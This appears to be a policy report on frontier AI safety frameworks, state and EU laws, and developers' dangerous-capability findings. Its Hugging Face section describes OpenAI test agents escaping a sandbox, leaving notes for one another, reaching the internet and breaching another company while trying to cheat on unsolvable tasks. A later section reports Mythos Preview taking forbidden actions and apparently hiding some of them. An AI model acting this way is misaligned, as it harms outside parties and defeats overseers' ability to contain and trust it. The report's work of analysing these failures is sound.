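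**Internal use.** Google requires safeguards against weapons and cyber misuse only for external releases. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its own employees. Its rules for misaligned models and automated research also cover "high-risk" internal uses, such as building security systems. OpenAI assesses released models and, "in some cases", internal ones that might get around human oversight. That wording could cover the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, but only if staff recognised the risk beforehand. Anthropic's reports must include any internal model that does large-scale research autonomously. If the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, by which time the model may have been in use for weeks.

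When Google assesses the risk of a release, it can consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If an equally capable model with weak safeguards is already available, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company reduce its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

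If comparison with other companies' models plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, its board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also promises to delay development, if necessary, in two situations involving models over its automated-research threshold. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close. The second is when all relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments and Anthropic's own protections are weaker.

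The reasoning behind these clauses is sensible. If an attacker can already download a model that explains how to make a weapon, withholding an equally capable but better protected model does little to stop the attack. A company that pauses alone may also lose its influence over how others behave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that good practices spread through a "Race to the Top", because recruits and customers favour companies that adopt them, and that this works better when the responsible company is in the lead.

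But the same clauses let the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone else. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in British and American tests. Now that its weights are public, a Western company could cite the model as a reason to relax its own cyber safeguards, and the next company could then cite that decision. OpenAI's condition that it must remain safer than the competitor slows this process but doesn't prevent it.

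**Objections inside the company.** Anthropic gives its staff the most explicit means to object. At least 200 employees can read the unredacted Risk Report, and anyone on the staff can report a suspected breach anonymously. If the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises that its contracts won't stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. The Responsible Scaling Officer could refuse to approve a release, but works for the company that wants it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the leadership can reject, and a board committee oversees the process. Google describes legal, compliance and safety reviews with ways to escalate a concern, but doesn't say who can stop a launch.

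Outsiders have a smaller role. Anthropic must get an external review when a Risk Report covers a model over the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. OpenAI's framework states only that the company "may" consult outside experts. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, welcomes the Risk Reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself.

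### California's SB 53

Before California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, a company could abandon its own safety framework without breaking any law written to prevent this. The act's main duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

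Each company must publish a framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, including the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use. The company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

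The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a model evading control, or a model carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If Heron attacked a water plant by itself, the attack could fall within this definition. If it instead helped a hacker who supervised every step, the cyberattack clause might not apply, even if the damage were the same.

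The rules on incidents have a similar gap. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A company must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company might therefore not have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt.

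**Who checks.** No state agency has to repeat the tests or verify the results. The framework must describe how the company uses outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require the company to use any. The law protects employees who work on safety from retaliation when they report a serious danger, and these employees may be best placed to notice a misleading report from the company.

California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk and for failing to follow the published framework. The maximum penalty per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. The state can't block a release, and a company with a vague framework has fewer commitments it can be penalized for breaking.

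### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Large developers will have to publish and follow a framework and report on new models, much as they do in California. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred, which is less time than California allows. The state is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers and publish annual reports. A permanent office could develop the expertise to ask difficult questions about a company's results, but the law doesn't require it to test models itself. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

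The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law relies on transparency instead, so New York, like California, has no power to stop a dangerous release.

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents.

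The Code of Practice fills in the details. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission how. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Meta refused, and xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Signatories must send the Commission's AI Office their full framework and, normally by the time a model goes on the market, a detailed report on its risks and tests. They must make their first report of a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The public may see much less, since companies have to publish summaries only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

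The reports also need updating. Every six months, OpenAI considers whether to revise the report on its most capable models. It sees no need for a revision if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a stronger model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

The Code generally requires independent outside evaluation as well as the company's own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after a proper search. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to help. A company that reports a suspiciously clean result therefore has to consider that someone might repeat the test, even if officials don't test every model.

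EU fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, several hundred times the largest penalty for a single violation in California or New York. Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But a developer doesn't need approval before launch, so a recall may come too late for an open-weight model.

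### The Western laws beside China's filing

China's regulator can hold a model back before launch, but its published test mostly covers content. The American states ask about the relevant dangers but cannot stop a release. The EU comes closest to combining relevant tests with real authority, although officials may receive the evidence only when the model goes on sale.

| System | Risks covered | Who tests | Power to block release | What the public sees |
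|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI filing | 31 content risks, with no specific test for weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control | The developer, then officials | Yes, in practice, before launch | Basic filing details, but no test results |
| California's SB 53 | Weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and serious crimes, evading control | The developer; outside evaluators are optional | None | The framework and summaries of results, with redactions |
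| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | The developer; outside evaluators are optional | None | Much the same as California, plus annual reports from the new office |
| EU AI Act with its Code | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | The developer, usually with independent evaluators; the Commission may also test | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but launch needs no approval | Summaries where necessary; the full reports go to the AI Office |

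## What dangerous capabilities have developers' own tests found?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai have all found dangerous or possibly dangerous abilities in their own models, and limited or delayed a release because of them. In biology, Anthropic and OpenAI acted without proof because their tests could not rule the danger out. In cybersecurity, the evidence became much firmer in 2026, when models began to break into real software during testing. OpenAI knew that its models were good at hacking, but it did not foresee from its tests that the models would attack another company while being tested.

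### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested whether it could help someone plan a biological attack. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used only basic internet resources, while other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans.

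In the system card, Anthropic reported average scores of 25% for the control group, 42% for people using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% for people using Opus 4. Opus 4's users scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. In its threat analysis, Anthropic had set the acceptable limit at 2.8 times and the level of significant extra risk at five times, so the model passed by this measure.

Anthropic decided that the result was too close to the limit to rule out the danger. The decision was reasonable because the groups were small and their scores varied widely. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been almost 2.9. The other evidence was mixed. Some outside experts told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed differently from any model they had tested, but it still did badly on important parts of the process, and every participant made critical mistakes.

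Anthropic launched Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, whose classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. The company also limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Because the weights are a very large file, the limit would make them slower to steal and give staff a better chance of noticing. Sonnet 4, whose users did only 1.70 times as well as the control group, kept the lighter protections.

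The trial may not have changed the decision about Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to apply these protections to its next top model even if it had not established that the model needed them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was well below the threshold but had improved on some biological tasks, and acting on that trend gave Anthropic time to build the classifiers. Anthropic also kept the option to remove the protections if later tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them.

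### ChatGPT agent and biological weapons

Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It was the first product that OpenAI treated as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

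Most of the gains were small. ChatGPT agent was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finding errors in laboratory protocols, but worse than the median expert. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, gave the agent ten questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5. The agent did no better than o3 on a set of hard virology questions. It also completed part of a task that, if completed in full, would let an attacker evade an established control and obtain a pathogen.

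Seven other experts spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it would be most useful to graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They also found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

OpenAI raised the rating because its earlier models were already close to the threshold and each new one was slightly better than the last. A company that raised its rating only when a new model was much more dangerous than its predecessor might never raise it, even if small gains added up to a large increase in danger.

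### OpenAI's ratings for cyberattacks

OpenAI still rated ChatGPT agent below High for cyberattacks. The agent couldn't break into a simulated online shop by itself or with hints, and succeeded only when testers gave it part of the solution as code.

In February 2026, OpenAI gave a model its first High rating for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests, based on skills that OpenAI had found in the most damaging attacks of the past:

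- **Finding and exploiting flaws.** The model tries to solve professional-level hacking puzzles.
- **Consistency.** The model attacks real flaws in web applications, and OpenAI measures how often it succeeds on a single attempt.
- **Whole attacks.** The model tries to break into a simulated network from start to finish.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first to pass all three. OpenAI had judged its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, not consistent enough for the High rating, but expected its models to reach that level soon. The new model scored 90% on the consistency test and the old one 87%, a difference of about one challenge out of 34, and when gaps are that small, luck partly determines when a rating changes.

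OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, since the simulated networks are easier to attack than well-defended real ones. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model had this level of ability. Chief executive Sam Altman sounded more certain, describing it as the first OpenAI model that "hits" the High level (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI released the model with automated monitoring and reserved some advanced cyber functions for approved users.

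Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached "critical", the rating above High. The company planned a broad release but limited the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented discovery of a dangerous capability came in April 2026, when Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview and withheld the model from general release.

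Anthropic's researchers tested Mythos Preview on about 7,000 entry points in open-source software, places where a program accepts input from outside. They graded the resulting crashes from tier 1 to tier 5, where an attacker takes complete control of what the program does next. Two earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each caused only one crash at tier 3. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten separate programs, all with the latest security fixes. In another test, it produced 181 working exploits, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*.

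These results need much less interpretation than those of a biology exam. The model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and wrote code that exploited them, without human help. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to combine separate flaws into a complete attack. Anthropic had not specifically trained it to do this, and the skill came with general improvements in programming and reasoning.

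Anthropic offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive work. The case comes close to a complete catch.

But Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. Anthropic explained in a footnote to the system card that its decision did not stem from the policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks. Under the policy, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. A less cautious company could have released Mythos Preview to everyone without violating the same policy.

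The discovery also came later than it might have. Anthropic's staff began using an early version widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic held this review, its first of the kind, because early signs in training suggested that the model was unusually capable. A day is enough to notice obvious misbehaviour, but probably not to learn the full extent of a model's hacking abilities.

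### GLM-5.3

In August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's cyber abilities.

Some of those abilities were intentional. Axios reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. In Z.ai's tests, the model scored 84.5%, slightly ahead of the best American models, on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds and confirms known flaws.

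GLM-5.3 had become surprisingly good at exploiting flaws. On ExploitBench, the test of Chrome's V8 engine on which Kimi K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai had not intended such a large jump, which came from rewarding the model during training for its work on vulnerabilities. Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still scored much higher, both above 76%.

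Z.ai used the two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards with selected security partners. It was already selling access to the model on its own servers, so it delayed only the release of the weights. Such a delay gives defenders some time to repair flaws, and Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 of them. The delay does much less to make the published model safe, since users can remove the improved safeguards.

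No published test in China's filing process would have measured this ability, and the accounts of the delay describe it as Z.ai's own decision. Z.ai also had commercial reasons to publicise the high hacking score, since it presented GLM-5.3 as a tool for defenders and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each company, while testing models it had not released, had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. The flaws are mathematical, so they are as old as the methods themselves. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics, are unaffected.

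Both companies reported the weaknesses to the US government. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Each company plans to move its systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than it had intended.

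This finding is solid, although the companies gave no figures and named no algorithms, so outsiders can't judge how large the advance is. An earlier case is better documented. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and to find a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a cipher used worldwide. Neither result affected systems in use.

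Withholding a model only partly addresses a discovery of this kind, because the mathematical flaw remains. If two American companies can independently find the same sort of weakness, a third developer may find it too. The lasting remedy is to replace the cryptography, so the main benefit of finding the weakness before release was extra time to do that.

### Who required the tests?

Developers assessed Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex as their own frameworks required, and all three assessments ended in precautionary decisions. The developer had a legal duty to follow its framework only for GPT-5.3-Codex, because only that model came out after California's SB 53 took effect.

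Most of the firm findings came from more open-ended work. Anthropic's researchers asked what Mythos Preview could break, Z.ai measured a skill it had been trying to improve, and both American companies explored what their models could do in cryptography. Neither company cited a framework threshold or legal duty as the reason for its cryptography tests. They described such testing as a way to learn what a model can do before release and to give defenders time.

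Whether an assessment reaches a firm conclusion depends more on its subject than on whether it is required. A tester can let a model attack a copy of real software and see whether the attack works, but can't let it build a pathogen. Astra fits this explanation, since OpenAI used the levels in its own framework to reach a firm conclusion about the model's cyber abilities.

Required and voluntary work also overlap. Anthropic has signed the European code, which covers cyberattacks, so it had some obligation to test for them regardless of its own policy. Frameworks probably also help indirectly by giving companies a reason to employ people who look for dangers.

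Still, a regulator that relied on a fixed list of tests would miss some of the most important discoveries. Nobody could have written a test question about a cryptographic weakness that was still unknown. Fixed tests can show that a model has mastered a known attack, but finding new kinds of attack takes researchers with time, computing power and permission to follow unexpected results.

### How OpenAI's tests led to the Hugging Face breach

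In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The models ran as agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept them off the internet. One of the few services they could reach was Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. OpenAI's full account shows that trouble with Artifactory had begun two months earlier.

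| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Tried to break through Artifactory during training, left notes there for one another, and reached the internet | An internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of Artifactory during an ExploitGym test | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that they did not need to stop the test |
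| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders found the takeover, blocked the known routes, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Found another flaw, reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Nobody connected the agents to the attack |
| 16–21 July | Took over more of OpenAI's own research systems | Staff investigated a new alert on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and told the public on 21 July |

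The agents ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

Hugging Face had detected the attack on its own and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Hugging Face did not know at the time which model was behind the attack. American models' safeguards could not distinguish a victim from an attacker and blocked some of Hugging Face's requests for help with the investigation, so it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead.

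The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some of those may be impossible. The agents had plenty of time and rarely gave up, so they looked for the answers elsewhere. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes.

OpenAI later found that it had accidentally encouraged such behaviour. In training, some agents had earned rewards by breaking into parts of their environment they were not meant to use, and this became more common as training went on. The evidence was in OpenAI's records, but staff recognised the pattern only when they reviewed them after the attack.

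### What earlier tests had shown

The breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol and, more importantly, an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI already had strong evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was good at hacking. In its first account of the breach, OpenAI (2026) cited British government tests showing that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could increasingly sustain long, complicated cyber operations.

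The tests had therefore caught GPT-5.6 Sol's capability, but OpenAI missed the weakness of the sandbox and the models' propensity to use such abilities against outsiders when a task got difficult. The research model's attack happened during the capability test itself. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to elicit their full abilities. Better elicitation also makes the test more dangerous, so the sandbox has to withstand the abilities that the testers are measuring.

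OpenAI has since measured how often its models try to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with the software and instructions that customers get. This result is more reassuring about ChatGPT than about research laboratories, where staff often run models without those protections.

Staff noticed the warnings in May and June, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand what they meant, which is the hardest part to excuse. In August, OpenAI concluded that it could have reacted sooner (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It has since shut down the research model and its derivatives, and it plans to automate more of its monitoring and put one team in charge of responding to incidents.

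### Problems that surfaced in use

Anthropic found smaller problems of the same kind. Mythos Preview passed its 24-hour review, but early versions then took some actions inside the company that Anthropic had clearly forbidden. In even rarer cases, a model seemed to hide what it had done. Anthropic also discovered late in its assessment that mistakes in its process could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities. To its credit, it published all this in the system card, but it wrote that it was not confident it had found every such problem.

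In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested several of each other's public models and found faults. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable to simulated abuse, but that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models. Anthropic's finding is more believable because it favours a competitor. However, the tests mostly concerned safeguards and behaviour, so they don't show that anyone had overlooked a dangerous capability.

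Real misuse is harder to trace to an assessment. In August 2026, the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. To decide whether a developer had missed something, an investigator would need to know which model the agents ran on, what its developer had tested, and how much the model contributed, and attackers have no reason to provide that information.

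### The record so far

In the table, "precaution" means the developer acted because it could not rule out a dangerous capability, and "firm" means testing demonstrated such a capability or the developer concluded it was present.

| Case | Main evidence | Strength | Found before release? | What prompted the find | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Users' bioweapon plans scored 2.53 times as high as the control group's | Precaution | Yes | Framework assessment | ASL-3 protections |
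| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Small gains in biology on top of earlier ones | Precaution | Yes | Framework assessment | Stronger biological safeguards |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Passed all three cyber tests | Precaution | Yes | Framework assessment | Monitoring and restricted functions |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Took complete control of ten fully patched programs | Firm | Yes, but staff were already using it | Security research | Access for selected defenders only |
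| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Exploit score rose from 24.4% to 54.4% | Firm | Before the weights, but not before paid access | Capability testing | Two-week delay of the weights |
| Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI rated it "critical" for cyberattacks | Firm | Yes | Framework assessment | Strongest abilities limited to trusted testers |
| Cryptography, December 2026 | New mathematical weaknesses; no figures published | Firm | Yes | Capability testing | Reported to the government, methods withheld |
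| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Models escaped a test and attacked another company | Miss | No, it surfaced in internal use | A security alert, after the victim had disclosed the attack | Research model shut down, new controls |
| Mythos Preview in internal use, 2026 | Rare forbidden actions, some apparently concealed | Partial miss | Before general release, but after internal use began | Internal use and later checks | Disclosed in the system card |

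The table's seven finds and two misses are not enough to estimate what share of dangerous capabilities developers catch. Counting all nine cases gives 78%, but the three precautionary finds may have been false alarms, and excluding them gives four out of six, or 67%. No one knows how many dangerous capabilities remain undiscovered. If developers had overlooked ten of these, the 78% would fall to 37%.

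The cases are not a fair sample either, because companies choose which findings to publish. A strong hacking result is more likely to attract customers than a failed safety process. The Hugging Face breach became public partly because the victim disclosed it first. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own systems, outsiders might have learned much less.

The rows also cover different kinds of findings. Several concern a capability, while the Hugging Face case concerns a propensity and a weak sandbox. GPT-5.6 Sol could count as a success for tests of hacking skill and a failure for tests of behaviour.

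Measuring a detection rate would require a different kind of experiment, in which someone gives a hidden dangerous ability to some models in a set and asks the developer's testers to identify those models without saying how many there are. The share they found would be the detection rate for that test and that kind of ability, and the share of harmless models they flagged would be the false-alarm rate.

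## Do developers do what their frameworks and commitments say?

The leading Western developers have kept many of the promises that outsiders can easily check, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting test results, but they have been less reliable when a promise could slow them down. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. California can now seek penalties from a company that breaks its own framework, but the company is still allowed to rewrite it, and the state does not appear to have penalised anyone yet.

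### The voluntary pledges

Governments asked AI companies to commit to safety tests before any law required them. In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test for dangers such as whether their models could help with weapons or cyberattacks, protect their models' weights, and report publicly on what their models could do. The first version applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so a new model slightly weaker than GPT-4 fell outside it. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's current best.

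Most of today's frontier safety frameworks stem from commitments that 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and that four more joined later. Each company agreed to publish a framework by February 2025, with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed similar pledges in December 2024 through the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed industry body. The newest pledges, from a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, concern sharing data about how people use AI and testing models in more languages, so a company could keep them without looking for dangerous capabilities.

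| Pledge | Who signed | Main promise on dangerous capabilities | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 16 companies by 2024 | Test for weapons, cyber and autonomy risks; protect weights | Public reports and bug bounties, but little about security |
| Seoul, 2024 | 20 companies, three of them Chinese | Publish a framework; stop if risks stay above its thresholds | Whether a framework exists and what it contains |
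| AI Industry Alliance, 2024 | 17 Chinese companies | Test models and be open about their abilities | What each company chooses to disclose |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Indian and international developers | None | Published usage data and language tests |

### What the frameworks promise

A developer's written promises need to be graded separately from whether it keeps them. The developer of Heron, the hypothetical programming assistant that can attack water plants, could publish an excellent policy on cyberattacks and never run a test.

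SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, has published the most detailed scoring of the framework documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

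The scores are low partly because the companies are being compared with industries that have managed danger for decades. The researchers therefore also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found among the 12 on each criterion. It would score 51%, almost three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, meaning who decides and who checks, where the combined best practices scored 75% and the median was 20%. For analysing risks and setting thresholds, the combined best practices scored only 28%. Companies could fix much of their governance by copying one another, but none has a good method for setting thresholds that others could copy.

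Many of the promises were also too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic documented anything like an executive in charge of risk. Most scored close to zero on searching for dangers not already on their lists, although such open-ended searches produced some of the most important finds of 2026.

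Stelling and colleagues measured whether a commitment was present, but a company may do more or less than it writes down. A low score therefore shows that outsiders have few written commitments to hold the company to, but it doesn't show that the company behaves badly.

### What companies have shown they do

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then searched for documents, published by the companies up to the end of 2024, showing that each company had met them. Two researchers scored every indicator separately. They agreed about 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

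The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple had 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but its results for individual companies imply 17%.)

The overall average is a poor guide to how well companies look for dangerous capabilities. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they don't make models that produce either. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red teaming covered all the risks named in the pledge, and only those two had agreements to share non-public information with the government.

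However, a company could score zero without breaking its word. The companies had promised to publish reports on their models but not evidence on most of the other commitments, and some had good reason to withhold information about security. The study also can't show how much the pledges changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already matched the pledge more closely.

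The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades AI companies on both their documents and their conduct. Seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. One group of indicators covers published frameworks, and another covers the risk assessments that companies have carried out on their current best models.

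| Company | Framework | Risk assessment in practice | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | D | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (none published) | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (none published) | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F (none published) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (none published) | F | F |

Companies with better frameworks also tend to do better testing, so a framework is some indication of how a company tests. But five of the nine companies got a lower grade for their testing than for their framework, and only Google DeepMind got a higher one. In 2025, Anthropic ran a trial to measure how much Claude Opus 4 helps people cause harm, but the reviewers found that no company had run such a trial on its current flagship model. They also found almost no genuinely independent review of companies' tests.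 OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad internal use.

Even the grades for conduct depend on what companies disclose, and the institute assumes that their official reports are true. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and one of its indicators rewards companies for endorsing a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. That indicator affects the overall grade but not the columns for frameworks and testing.

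### Chinese signatories and Chinese rules

Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI are the three Chinese developers that signed the Seoul pledges. Reports that none of them had met the pledges appear to be right about the central promise, which was to publish a framework. None of the 12 frameworks that existed in December 2025 came from a Chinese company, and the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai still had none in June 2026. The Index doesn't cover MiniMax or 01.AI, so either could have published one in 2026.

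Eight of the 20 signatories had failed to publish a framework by December 2025, and five of those eight were from outside China. One of the five, the French company Mistral, has the lowest score in the Index.

Chinese companies may have less reason to make public promises because a regulator already sets requirements for them. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) commended some practices that Chinese rules require. In the 2026 edition, the institute attributed the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely to the Chinese regulatory environment. It also criticised relying entirely on government guidance as "complete passivity".

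All three companies got an F for dangerous-capability testing, where Chinese rules earned them no credit. The institute notes that no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier risks, which fits what the security self-assessment covers. Still, a company can act responsibly without having promised to. Two months after the Index stopped collecting evidence, Z.ai tested GLM-5.3's hacking abilities and delayed publishing the model's weights.

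### Late and missing reports

A promise to publish a system card with a model is one of the easiest to check, since anyone can see whether the card appeared. In 2025, three large developers released important models without a system card.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 without a model card. It said that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. It published a short card about three weeks later, when the public was already using the model. That August, 60 British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul pledges. Google replied that it was keeping the pledges and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

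OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a separate system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. This was reasonable if the model added no new risk, but it left OpenAI to decide which of its models the public should be able to check.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card about six weeks later. Soon after the launch, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had run dangerous-capability tests, but xAI had not published any results at that point.

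Because of these delays, outsiders could not question the evidence before release, when an objection would have been most useful. The delays do not show that any company skipped its tests or missed a danger.

### The retreat from pausing

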